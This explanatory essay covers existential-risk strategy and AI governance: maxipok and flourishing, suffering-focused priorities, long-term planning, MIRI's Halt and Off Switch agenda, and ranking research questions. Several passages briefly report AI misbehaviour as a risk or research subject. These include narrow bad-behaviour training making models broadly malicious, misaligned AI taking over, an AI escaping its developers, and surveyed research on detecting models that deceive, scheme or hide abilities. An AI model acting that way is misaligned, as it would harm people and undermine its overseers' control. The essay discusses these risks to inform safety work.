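Existential security leaves open what humanity should do once it is safe. Groups with different values disagree about that, and about how much safety matters compared with other goals.

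Bostrom's rule, *maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. His main reason for focusing on catastrophe is that it would destroy enormous future value. He also wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He suggested that many civilisations with a good enough start would approach the best possible path over time. If so, a group does not have to choose between good futures, because they will all eventually lead to about the same outcome.

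*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper published by Forethought, treats this sharp division as the main defence of maxipok and argues that it is probably not real. It imagines a century in which terrorists with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone. A strong world government could remove the risk, but it would be somewhat authoritarian for ever, and this would make the whole future 5% less valuable. To compare the options, let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Using 0 for the world without the government and 1 for the world with it, the paper divides the government's effect into two parts:

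(*P*₁ − *P*₀)*K*₀ + *P*₁(*K*₁ − *K*₀).

If the future without the government is worth 100 units, this comes to

(1 − 0.99) × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100) = 1 − 5 = −4 units.

Maxipok counts only the first part, the gain in safety, so it recommends the government even though the overall effect is bad.

The paper gives several reasons to expect a wide range of possible futures. A permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care. Different groups might also divide up outer space, in which case the value of the future would depend on how much space each group controlled.

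In the discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter version of the paper, Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that maxipok is a rule of thumb, so people should judge it by how often it leads to good decisions compared with other rules, and one bad result doesn't refute it. He also found a weaker version of the sharp division plausible, in which most permanent mistakes that would keep humanity from the best futures would lose more than 90% of the possible value. Mistakes that large are existential catastrophes by definition, so preventing them is already part of following maxipok. If he is right, the two sides will often recommend the same work, though they will still disagree about permanent losses as small as 5%.

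Forethought aims to do more than avoid catastrophe. In *Better Futures* (2025), Forethought co-founder William MacAskill distinguished *surviving*, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *flourishing*, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He measured flourishing as a share of the value of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve, and called a future "near-best" if it reaches at least 90% of that value.

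His central argument is that flourishing has more room for improvement than survival. Suppose that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, but that a surviving civilisation will achieve only 10% of the possible value. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 10% = 2% of the possible value. Ensuring that a surviving civilisation flourishes fully would add 0.8 × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising the value that a surviving civilisation achieves from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as guaranteeing survival.

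The result depends heavily on the two estimates, which are close to MacAskill's own views. If survival and flourishing were both put at 50%, the two problems would be equally large. The calculation also leaves out how much of each problem a group could solve. On MacAskill's numbers, work on flourishing could be up to 36 times harder than work on survival and still be as valuable. He considers the difficulty of this work the strongest objection to his view, and claims only that flourishing is "in the same ballpark of priority" as survival.

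In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposed aiming for *viatopia*, an intermediate state in which society is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. His provisional description includes material abundance, very low catastrophic risk, an ability to avoid war, and decision-making that lets better arguments win over time. Viatopia requires more than existential security, because a society could be safe and have many options but still be bad at choosing between them.

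The Center on Long-Term Risk instead prioritizes reducing suffering. Its *About us* page says that suffering, especially extreme suffering, "cannot be easily outweighed by large amounts of happiness". The center's main argument in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) is that people tend to imagine either extinction or utopia and overlook the possibility that humanity or AI could survive and spread suffering through space. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, Anthony DiGiovanni adds that this suffering could be deliberate or an unintended result of pursuing some other large goal.

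The weight given to suffering relative to happiness can determine whether survival is a good objective. Suppose a future has 100 units of happiness and 5 units of suffering. If a unit of suffering counts the same as a unit of happiness, the future is worth 95. If suffering counts ten times as much, it is worth 50, and if it counts 40 times as much, it is worth −100. Anyone who gives suffering more than 20 times the weight of happiness should therefore think that making this future more likely does harm. MacAskill estimates the weight at roughly 4 to 10.

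One commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubted that the far future would contain many lives with more suffering than happiness, because people living such lives could end them. The commenter made an exception for beings that someone creates and torments to threaten others. But the argument assumes that the beings can end their own lives, which farm animals, for example, cannot do.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's objective has led it to some unusual projects. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it is drafting policies for AI companies on "safe Pareto improvements", which are changes to how AI systems bargain that should leave every side at least as well off. The centre hopes these changes will prevent catastrophic conflicts. It also studies how its own interventions could backfire, a particular concern after its former director came to doubt whether anyone could tell if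 such work did more good than harm.

Groups with different objectives can benefit from the same research. The centre helped discover that training an AI model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it malicious in many other situations. It studies this because malicious AI systems might cause suffering on purpose, but the finding is just as useful to people who mainly want humanity to survive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done follow-up research.

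### When an end state is a poor guide

An end state may be too distant to reason about if a group's members cannot say which of next year's projects would help reach it, or if their answers depend on technology that nobody understands yet. Some people would give up on end states and solve the most urgent problems one at a time, an approach that the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot in favour of this, but he expects superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans in every area) to cause many huge problems at once. People would then need some way to decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time to prepare.

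His solution is to choose a nearer target, just as lost adventurers who don't know where they should end up can still head for higher ground and look around. Convergence likewise suggested that a group might first pursue a theory of victory that is easier to achieve but would not last, and use the extra time to develop a sustainable one. Even if a safe superintelligence were much better than people at working out where society should go, as a reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested it might be, people would still have to decide who builds and controls it.

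An end state can also be too vague to exclude any action. A group should worry if every project its members propose seems to serve the objective. Viatopia is open to this criticism because it includes both material abundance and very low catastrophic risk, so people who want to speed up AI and people who want to slow it down could both claim to be working towards it. MacAskill accepts in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* that the case for this work "stands or falls" with the concrete actions people can take. He lists several, including slowing down the period in which AI rapidly improves itself and making early commitments explicitly temporary. These proposals do exclude some actions. For example, a group that accepted them would have to oppose a treaty that permanently divided up space, even if every government liked it.

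Finally, other people may find the end state or the route to it unacceptable. The clearest warning sign is that the plan works only if someone forces them to go along with it. Shortly after the bombing of Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested that the United States use its temporary monopoly on nuclear weapons to make other countries disarm, fighting one or two short wars if necessary. An international authority would then control all the bombs. Albert Einstein also wanted a world government, but he rejected preventive war. According to Convergence, he thought even a victory would leave Western Europe in ruins and require policing the Soviet Union for generations.

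Survival has the advantage of being easier to agree on. Another commenter on *Against Maxipok* thought that the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values, or even which way of making decisions, should become permanent. Viatopia partly avoids this problem because it doesn't commit anyone to a final destination. But it still requires agreement on how society should make decisions, and critics can object that a small community is choosing for everyone.

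In a reply to MacAskill's essay, Charbel-Raphael warned that shared values usually come from history, not design, though he thought the UN Charter had aligned countries without making them alike. He sketched principles for any organisation building superintelligence to sign, including keeping humanity's options open and preventing dangerous concentrations of power. A moratorium could satisfy both if no single government controlled its enforcement. An AI leviathan would have trouble satisfying the second, because it is supposed to be more powerful than everyone else.

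## Working back from the objective to intermediate goals

A group that has settled on a long-term objective still needs intermediate goals, the changes in the world that would make the objective more likely. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), Luke Muehlhauser, who then led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, reported that he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, and that there was very little consensus on which would do more good than harm. The veterans also disagreed about more basic questions, such as whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years before, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion.

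People who disagree about whether slower progress is safer will also disagree about many of the goals that depend on the answer, such as a tax on very large AI training runs. Both sides may want humanity to survive, so restating that objective doesn't resolve the disagreement.

Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks that made the problem hard to fix with money. The first was a shortage of suitable people. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world put the long-term future first, and very few of those had the right skills for AI governance. The second was that Open Philanthropy rarely knew which goals were good, so it couldn't easily get around the shortage by paying other people to pursue them. It could pay outsiders to find out, but the third bottleneck was the difficulty of defining useful projects for people who aren't thinking about the long-term future, because their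 concerns affect how they approach the question. For instance, an economist studying AI and jobs might never ask whether mass unemployment would make governments race harder.

Muehlhauser accepted that a funder can act without waiting for everyone to agree, but he took the disagreement as a sign that the answers really were unclear. Open Philanthropy therefore funded work on the few goals it had come to consider clearly good, such as certain kinds of alignment research and raising awareness of how hard it is to be confident that a complex AI system is safe. It also funded strategy research, training and career support.

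He advised individuals to build skills and credibility for an "AI crunch time", when people would make many of the most important decisions. He guessed that this period, if it came before 2100, would most likely start between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years. People who disagree about how fast AI should progress can still share the goal of having capable colleagues in influential jobs. But sharing that goal only postpones the disagreement, because an official who gains influence still has to decide whether to push for faster or slower progress.

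### Staggered plans

Governments have more practice at planning for distant goals. *A practical guide to long-term planning* (2021), by a policy adviser who had worked with British officials, reports that almost all the plans the author found become more detailed as they get closer to the present. They start with a vision of what the policy should achieve, often with no date. This is followed by a few high-level targets 10 to 30 years away, more detailed targets a few years away, and finally the actions needed to meet those. In a well-run plan, someone also checks progress.

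British climate policy works this way. The Climate Change Act 2008, as amended in 2019, commits the country to net zero emissions by 2050. The Climate Change Committee then recommends "carbon budgets", which are emissions targets for 5 to 15 years ahead, and the government works out which policies would meet them. These intermediate targets make the 2050 target usable. A minister who knows only the 2050 target can't easily tell whether to approve a new gas power station. With a carbon budget, the minister can add the station's emissions to the rest and see whether the total is too high.

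The vision has to last longer than any one government, so the guide recommends getting broad agreement on it first. Wales held a national conversation about what people wanted before it set long-term goals in law. The guide suggests that people concerned about existential risk do something similar by agreeing on a vision for 20 to 30 years ahead and then on a range of ten-year targets, which it says "should be fairly achievable".

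Muehlhauser's experience suggests that it would be harder than that. Carbon budgets meet both of Bostrom's requirements for a signpost, because governments can measure emissions and scientists agree that lower emissions mean less warming. AI governance has few goals like that. Everyone at a workshop could agree on a list of ten-year targets, but this wouldn't show whether slower AI progress makes a catastrophe less likely. The author did acknowledge that, on some topics, the exercise might show that people should do more research and hold off on policy.

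Organisations rarely set even high-level targets more than about 30 years ahead. The guide cites a book, *The Good Ancestor*, which found it very difficult to identify businesses or governments that plan further than this. Climate forecasts for 2100 give governments a reason to act, but they set their targets for earlier dates. The 30-year limit is rough, since 2050 was about 40 years away when Parliament passed the original Act.

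The author took this as evidence that the future is too uncertain for longer plans, and that the best aim is usually to be in a good position in 30 years to deal with whatever comes next. Political incentives could also explain the lack of longer plans. British ministers expect to be in power for only 1.5 to 2 years, and the Treasury estimates a policy's effects over five years. The author replied that plans still concentrate on the next few decades even in forestry and climate policy, where people have good reasons to look further ahead. Two fields are limited evidence, but they suggest that politics is not the only cause.

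One reader objected that some actions, such as saving money for future generations or improving people's values, could affect events much later than that. The author agreed but thought people would still need nearer goals to organise the work.

The 30-year limit makes little difference to a group that expects transformative AI in five years. Such a group must fit all its targets into those five years and has little time to recover if an early one turns out to be wrong.

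### Plans that change with events

Some plans cover longer periods because they don't fix every step in advance. In an *adaptive plan*, planners decide at the start what they will monitor and which observations, or triggers, would make them change course. They also try to keep later options open. The British Environment Agency has an adaptive plan for tidal flooding in the Thames Estuary that runs to 2100. In a simple adaptive plan, planners might reserve land now for a higher flood wall but build it only after the sea has risen by a certain amount.

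A group working on AI could, for example, support voluntary safety standards until tests show that a potentially dangerous ability has reached a set level, and then campaign for a moratorium. That level has to be low enough to leave time for a response. If governments needed two years to negotiate a moratorium and the ability doubled every six months, it would double four times during the negotiations. The group would therefore have to start campaigning when the ability was only a sixteenth of the dangerous level, and many people would probably think it was overreacting.

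Sea level is easier to plan around than AI because it rises slowly and engineers can measure it. A group choosing a trigger for AI has to guess which ability matters, how quickly it will improve and how long governments will take to respond.

### Choosing a cause or planning within one

In a reply to *A practical guide to long-term planning*, a reader named Toby wrote that its author and the "longtermist" community were trying to do different things. Longtermists mainly use their concern for the distant future to choose which problems to work on. If existential risks are far more important than typical problems, most of the benefit comes from choosing to work on them, and the work itself may not need a long plan. For instance, someone could choose nuclear disarmament for the sake of future generations and then spend a few years trying to restore a lapsed treaty on nuclear missiles. But eliminating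 all nuclear weapons by the end of the century would require a long-term plan.

The author mostly agreed, but thought planning tools could also help people choose between causes. The author regularly had to choose whether to talk to politicians about AI, biological risks or better institutions, and wanted more scenarios and estimates of the risks over the next few decades to help decide.

Another reader asked what the 30-year vision for misaligned AI would be, and what was wrong with the existing approach of doing alignment research, warning important people and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. The reader wanted to see the method applied to an existential risk before accepting that it was useful. The author replied that people don't need the method when the solution is technical and fairly obvious, such as research on how AI systems work internally, but that it would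 be more useful for a problem like making sure that whoever develops transformative AI has good incentives.

Toby's point explains why a group can do valuable work without a detailed long-term plan. But the group still needs intermediate goals. For example, someone who chooses AI as a cause has to decide whether to try to slow AI development.

### Asking the specialists

Rethink Priorities ran its 2022 survey partly in response to the lack of clarity Muehlhauser had described. In October and November of that year, it contacted 229 people it believed were knowledgeable about AI governance, and 107 of them (47%) responded. The group asked respondents what their theory of victory was, how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 possible intermediate goals, and which other goals they would suggest. It also asked how likely they thought an existential catastrophe from AI was and when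 they expected transformative AI.

Rethink Priorities hasn't made the ratings public. It gives a summary of the results to people who request access and expects them to follow its rules about sharing it. The public description therefore shows what Rethink Priorities asked the specialists, but not which goals they favoured or how much they disagreed.

The survey's design is still useful because it asked each person about both goals and theories of victory. The researchers could check whether people who wanted a moratorium, for example, favoured different goals from people who wanted to help a careful company stay ahead. If both groups liked a goal, a funder could support it without first deciding which theory was right. But a survey can only show what specialists believe. Many of them read the same papers and talk to each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the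 same number of people who formed their opinions independently.

The list of goals is also dated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022, and public interest in AI made possible some policies that had seemed unrealistic a few months earlier. One of the people who worked on the survey later warned readers that they might notice some odd omissions, though two training programmes had put the report on their reading lists.

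### Checking goals against several visions

*Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues at the think tank IAPS, compares goals without first having to choose a theory of victory. It describes nine "strategic visions", or high-level views of how humanity could safely get through the transition to powerful AI. BlueDot's *Visions of Victory*, part of a course on AI policy, explains that the visions differ mainly in whether companies or governments control AI and in whether development is centralised or spread among many developers.

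The IAPS researchers rated each vision on how feasible it is and how well it deals with three dangers: misaligned AI systems taking over, countries going to war because of competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power. They then assessed how desirable possible policy objectives would be under each vision. Finally, they identified the cruxes that lead people to prefer one vision to another, such as how quickly AI will progress and how much it will change the balance of power between countries.

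Better cybersecurity at AI companies came out as desirable in almost all of the visions, but increasing the United States' lead over China did not. A larger lead might help if the plan is for the United States to develop powerful AI first, but it looks less valuable if safety depends on keeping a balance of power.

Even cybersecurity can have drawbacks. The MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher discuss a scenario in which the United States and China each hold back from dangerous projects because the other would sabotage them. This requires security good enough to keep AI models away from terrorists but poor enough for rival governments to see what is happening and interfere, so a company with perfect security would upset the arrangement.

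A goal that does well under every vision isn't always the best choice. Suppose that improving security would be worth 3 units of benefit under any vision. Widening the US lead would be worth 8 units if the country should develop powerful AI first, but would do 6 units of harm if safety depends on a balance of power. If *p* is the probability that the country should develop it first, widening the lead is worth

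8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 14*p* − 6 units.

This is more than 3 only if *p* is above about 64%. A group that is unsure should work on security, while one that is 80% confident should try to widen the lead. The confident group would expect that to be worth 5.2 units, but if it is wrong, it will do serious harm, and other groups may be working against it.

A group also shouldn't simply count the visions that support a goal. Some of the nine may be much more likely to work than others, and the count would change if someone split one vision into two. A goal that helps a little under every vision also doesn't necessarily make any of them succeed. For example, good cybersecurity can stop a rival from stealing an AI model, but the company that built the model could still lose control of it.

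### MIRI's path from a Halt to a research question

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, chose one end state and worked back from it. They wrote this research agenda for the Technical Governance Team at MIRI, which had recently shifted its focus from technical research to policy and communication. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, arranged under four scenarios. The team rated the level of risk in each:

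| Scenario | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Countries agree to stop dangerous AI development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government races to build superintelligence and control AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Companies continue with little government involvement | High | High | Medium | Medium |
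| Threat of Sabotage | Great powers hold each other back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

"Harmful lock-in" means that bad values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent. The Halt is rated best or joint best in every column. But the ratings are the team's own judgements of how dangerous each scenario would be if it happened, not how likely anyone is to bring it about. The agenda separately lists "difficult to implement" as one of the Halt's disadvantages.

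In a Halt, countries would ban the development and use of the most advanced AI everywhere until researchers had good reason to believe it was safe to continue, which could take decades. Barnett and Scher accepted that there wasn't enough political support for this in 2025. Their immediate goal was therefore an *Off Switch*, the technology, laws and institutions governments would need to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide if they decided to. They argued that even people who aren't worried about misaligned AI should want one, because it would also help against terrorists.

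Most of the agenda's questions about the Halt concern how to build the Off Switch and what to do after using it. The team expected up to three stages: dealing with any immediate emergency, such as an AI system that has escaped from its developers; a pause of months or years while governments set up better controls; and a moratorium for as long as necessary. The agenda also includes questions about making a US National Project less dangerous, which the team opposed but thought might happen anyway. It labels questions that are too vague to start on and those that suit government staff or AI developers best.

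The following table traces one branch, from the objective to a question that a single researcher could start on.

| Question | The agenda's answer |
|---|---|
| How can humanity avoid extinction from AI? | Halt dangerous AI development worldwide |
| How can a Halt become possible if governments don't want one yet? | Build an Off Switch in advance |
| What would governments have to control during the first pause? | AI chips, and the security of AI models and research secrets |
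| What else could they control if that isn't enough? | Perhaps the work of expert researchers |
| How could they keep experts away from dangerous research? | Unanswered, though monitoring that protects privacy is one idea |
| How have governments persuaded scientists to avoid certain research in the past? | Unanswered, but former Soviet nuclear scientists are a possible case study |

The step from chips to researchers is the least obvious. Chips are convenient to control because few companies make them, advanced AI needs thousands of them, and large data centres are hard to hide. But researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with less computing power. In December 2025, MIRI's team published an analysis suggesting that the computing power needed to match an existing AI model might fall by a factor of 60 each year. If so, a model that takes 60,000 chips to train this year would take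 1,000 next year and about 17 the year after. Inspectors who could find 60,000 chips would probably miss 17. Even if the computing power needed fell by a factor of only three each year, the same model would take fewer than 7,000 chips after two years. A lasting Halt might therefore have to slow this research as well.

The case study at the bottom of the table is a manageable project. After the Cold War, governments gave former Soviet scientists incentives not to work on nuclear technology. A historian could find out what the scientists received, how anyone checked what they were doing, and how many went back to weapons work. The answers might help people design a similar programme for AI researchers.

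The team has since developed this branch in a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would limit the computing power used to train AI and ban some kinds of research. Governments would check on the research by interviewing people and encouraging whistleblowers, among other methods. Small training runs would need no approval or monitoring. The team's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how an international authority and its inspectors could enforce the research ban. It leaves open which research to ban, and inspectors would not know what to look for until someone decides that.

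*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans to stop dangerous AI by the technical abilities each would need. It suggests that restricting research would help, but that at least some plans might delay dangerous AI by decades without it.

### Where critics would leave the chain

Barnett and Scher list the assumptions that would change their plans if wrong. One is that alignment is a hard technical problem. Someone who thinks developers will probably solve it in time would reject the first answer in the table, because the benefits of AI might then be worth more than the extra safety of a Halt.

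*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024), written for Convergence Analysis, finds that international cooperation on developing AI works best if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. It concludes that a global moratorium might be necessary if alignment is very hard or transformative AI is extremely close, but rates a moratorium the least viable of the strategies it compares. People could therefore agree with MIRI about the danger and still work on something else because they think a Halt has almost no chance.

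Feasibility also came up in the discussion of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. One reader doubted that a long pause could last, since a single country might break it and others would have trouble checking. A defender of the agenda replied that this depends on "breakout time", or how long it would take someone to develop dangerous AI after deciding to cheat. Governments could lengthen it by, for example, getting rid of all advanced AI chips, because a cheat would then need a long time to make new ones and would be easy to detect. This is a reasonable answer to the technical problem, but it makes the political one worse because governments would have to give up more.

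Another reader complained that the agenda doesn't separate extinction from catastrophes that humanity could recover from, such as most wars. Separating them wouldn't change the team's main conclusion, because the Halt has the best or joint best rating for every kind of risk and so ranks first however they are weighted. But it could change the order of the other scenarios. For example, the US National Project and Light-Touch have the same rating for loss of control, but someone who worries most about terrorists misusing AI should prefer the National Project, while someone who worries most about a permanent dictatorship should prefer Light-Touch.

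Someone who wants a Halt might still reject some steps towards it. The agenda includes the question of how to concentrate more AI development in the United States, because a country with a large lead could pause by itself and use the time to negotiate with others. One reader thought most governments were more afraid of a rival with advanced AI than of misaligned AI. If so, they might see this concentration as a threat, which could increase the risk of war that the team wants to reduce.

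The branch about researchers is weak if AI systems take over most AI research, because keeping human experts away from it then wouldn't slow it down much. Barnett and Scher acknowledged that AI systems might already have taken over by the time of a Halt. In that case, the Soviet case study would be of little use, even if everything above it in the table were correct.

A long chain of intermediate goals is fragile even if each step is plausible. If a project depends on five independent assumptions, each 80% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only about 33% (0.8⁵). Projects far from the final objective are safer if they would also help in other ways. For example, research on checking what AI companies do with their chips could also be useful for a less ambitious treaty.

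Others would prefer not to start from a fixed end state. Leicht, in *The New AI Policy Frontier*, writes that AI policy long aimed at a carefully conceived future of centralised and well-controlled AI, but that people have begun moving towards more flexible and decentralised proposals. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend that governments build their ability to deal with AI while avoiding too much regulation in the short term. They argue that some policies can reduce risk without slowing innovation much. Like the Off Switch, their plan would prepare governments for decisions they may have to make later. But MIRI's team expects that governments will eventually need to stop AI development and wants them to prepare for that in particular.

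In June 2026, Anthropic gave some support to the middle of MIRI's chain when it wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop work on the most advanced AI. This endorsed something close to an Off Switch, but not a Halt that might last for decades. MIRI's newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) welcomed the statement and urged readers to ask their political representatives to support an international halt.

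## Ranking the research questions

Working back from an objective usually produces more questions than a group can answer. MIRI's agenda lists about 400, and a small team may finish only a few studies a year. Many groups narrow the list by scoring each question on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People first used these criteria to compare causes for donors, and 80,000 Hours turned them into a formula. According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Three factor framework for focus area selection*, the formula multiplies three factors: how much better the world would be if the whole problem were solved, how solvable the problem is, and how neglected it is.

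Precise definitions show why the factors multiply. Importance is the value of solving the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that people would solve with 1% more resources. Neglectedness is the percentage that one more dollar adds to the resources. The units then cancel:

(value / share solved) × (share solved / % more resources) × (% more resources / dollar) = value / dollar.

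Suppose a full answer to a question is worth 1,000 units, groups already spend $5 million on it, and 1% more money would produce 0.2% of the answer. An extra $50,000 is 1% more, so it is worth 0.2% × 1,000 = 2 units. If groups were spending only $500,000, the same $50,000 would be 10% more and worth nearly 20 units. Because the factors are multiplied, a question that nobody can answer scores zero, however important it is, and so does one whose answer would change nobody's plans.

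Neglectedness matters only if early work on a problem achieves more than later work. *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight. In a new field, early work may achieve less. On Convergence's S-curve, the first researchers make slow progress because they are still clarifying the concepts, and the next ones benefit from this groundwork. A question that ten people are working on might then be a better choice than one that nobody is.

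Double counting happens because the everyday meanings of importance, tractability and neglectedness overlap. A question that nobody is working on is neglected, but it may also seem more important, because the problem is still there, and more tractable, because nobody has tried the obvious approaches. Suppose a question deserves 3 out of 5 for importance, 3 for tractability and 4 for neglectedness, which multiply to 36. If its neglect also raises the other two scores to 4, the total becomes 64. One remedy is to rate the importance and tractability of every question as if nobody were working on it.

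Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (back-of-the-envelope calculations) describes another way to inflate a score. People sometimes define a problem broadly when they rate its importance but narrowly when they count who is working on it. For example, someone might imagine how much better the world would be if all major institutions made good decisions, then count only the few people whose job is "improving institutional decision-making". That count leaves out many others who help, such as auditors and civil service reformers.

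Defining a problem broadly can also make it look more tractable than it is. Lizka imagines a project to vaccinate 100 people that expands its mission to include 100,000 more in a war zone where nobody can reach them. The problem is now about 1,000 times as important. A common rule of thumb is that tractability rarely differs between problems by more than a factor of 100, so a careless analyst might divide by 100 and conclude that the project has become ten times as good. But the money would still vaccinate only the original 100 people. An analyst could make the same mistake with a research question such as "How should humanity govern outer space?", because its importance comes from billions of years of possible history, very little of which a researcher can influence.

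Lizka trusts these estimates most for narrow, similar problems that people can imagine solving, such as malaria and diabetes, and few questions about existential risk fit that description.

### How one error changes the order

Suppose a group scores three questions from 1 to 5 on each factor, with invented numbers:

| Question | Importance | Tractability | Neglectedness | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
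| How could inspectors find a secret AI training run? | 4 | 3 | 4 | 48 |
| How could countries stop a leader from using AI to seize power? | 5 | 3 | 3 | 45 |
| How could governments detect an engineered pandemic sooner? | 5 | 4 | 2 | 40 |

The group would choose the question about inspectors. But two sensible people could easily disagree by one point about its tractability, and if the correct score is 2, its product is 32 and it falls from first place to last.

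Errors in several factors compound, so a group that overestimates all three by 20% gets a product 73% too high (1.2³ = 1.73). Lizka recommends checking how the result changes when someone with a different worldview adjusts several scores together. For example, a person who doubts that countries would ever admit inspectors might lower the first question's importance and tractability by a point each, halving its product to 24.

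The order also depends on what the numbers mean. If the group multiplies the scores, a 4 counts twice as much as a 2. On some scales, each extra point means ten times as much, and then the group should add the scores instead. In this example, all three questions would then tie at 11.

### The IAPS survey of technical research

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) ranks technical research on the reliability and security of AI by two of the three factors. The survey was done for IAPS, the think tank that compared the nine strategic visions. Earlier overviews of the field, including the Singapore Consensus, described research areas without ranking them.

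The team listed 105 areas in 20 categories and invited 515 researchers to rate them, starting with the lead authors of important papers in each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded. Each chose the categories they knew about and said how far they agreed with two statements about each area, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"):

- *Importance:* solving the area's main problems and putting the solutions into practice would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or doing more than $10 billion of economic damage.
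- *Tractability:* an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the ratings and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25. They had no separate rating for neglectedness, though respondents who thought an area already had plenty of money would presumably expect less from an extra $10 million. The team left 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated their importance or their tractability. These are the top five and bottom three of the other 76, with the number of raters in brackets:

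| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities will emerge as AI models get larger | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Testing whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing whether models deceive or manipulate people, plot in secret or understand their own situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
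| 4 | Monitoring what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Testing models' hacking abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| 74 | Why models work well with far more parameters than they seem to need | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) | 6.67 |
| 75 | Which solutions training methods tend to favour | 2.67 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 6.22 |
| 76 | How training moves a model towards fewer errors | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

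Nine of the top 15 areas concern measuring, detecting or monitoring harm, while the theory of how AI models learn ranked last. Research on interactions between several AI agents also ranked highly, with every area in that category in the top 30.

Some security research scored high on importance but low on tractability. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it, ranked only 31st, although the IAPS comparison of strategic visions found better cybersecurity desirable in almost all of them. Respondents could think such protection essential and still doubt that $10 million would achieve much in two years. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that governments and other funders with more money and patience pay for this work. A funder with $100 million should therefore not simply follow this ranking.

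### How far to trust the order

The respondents made 546 assessments, an average of about five for each of the 105 areas. Between 3 and 16 people rated each area in the ranking.

An area's rank can depend heavily on one person's rating. All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had chosen "neutral" instead, the area's promise score would have been 18.42, and it would have ranked sixth.

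A rough calculation gives the uncertainty for a more typical area. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. O'Brien and colleagues found less variation than this in the areas where experts agreed most and more in those where they agreed least. With four raters, the standard error of an average is 1/√4 = 0.5. If an area averages 4 on both scales, its promise is 16, with a standard error of about

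√((4 × 0.5)² + (4 × 0.5)²) = √8 ≈ 2.8.

A score of 16 therefore has a 95% range of about 10.5 to 21.5. "Pluralistic value alignment", which aims to make AI serve people with different values, has these averages and four raters on each scale. It ranked 19th, but scores in that range cover every place from 1st to 61st.

On the same assumptions, a survey would need around 15 raters per area to distinguish the first-ranked area from the fifteenth, and around 250 to distinguish two areas one point apart. Only three areas had at least 15 raters on both scales. One of them, finding abilities that a model has hidden or that nobody has measured, ranked sixth, and its 16 raters largely agreed. The same calculation using the actual variation in their ratings gives a range of about 17.0 to 20.2, so a funder has better evidence for this area than for the one ranked first.

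The ranking would have problems even with more raters. Different people rated different areas, so a field with harsh judges would rank lower. Each area in the theory of deep learning had three raters, who may well have been the same three people, since respondents chose whole categories. One pessimist could then have lowered several areas. The survey also invited people to judge their own fields, where they have reasons to think that more money would help. All but one of the 53 respondents rated at least one area 4 or higher on both scales.

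O'Brien and colleagues also broke their own rule when they selected the 15 "most promising" areas. They wrote that each averaged at least 4 on both scales, but two averaged only 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. Applying the rule would replace those two with pluralistic value alignment and an area on transparency and communication protocols.

The survey paper calls its results "directional" and advises readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. The results give fairly good reason to prefer testing and monitoring over the theory of how models learn, but very little reason to prefer the second-ranked area over the tenth. Anyone can check this because the ratings are public, unlike those from Rethink Priorities' 2022 survey of intermediate goals.

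### The Delphi study of AI risks

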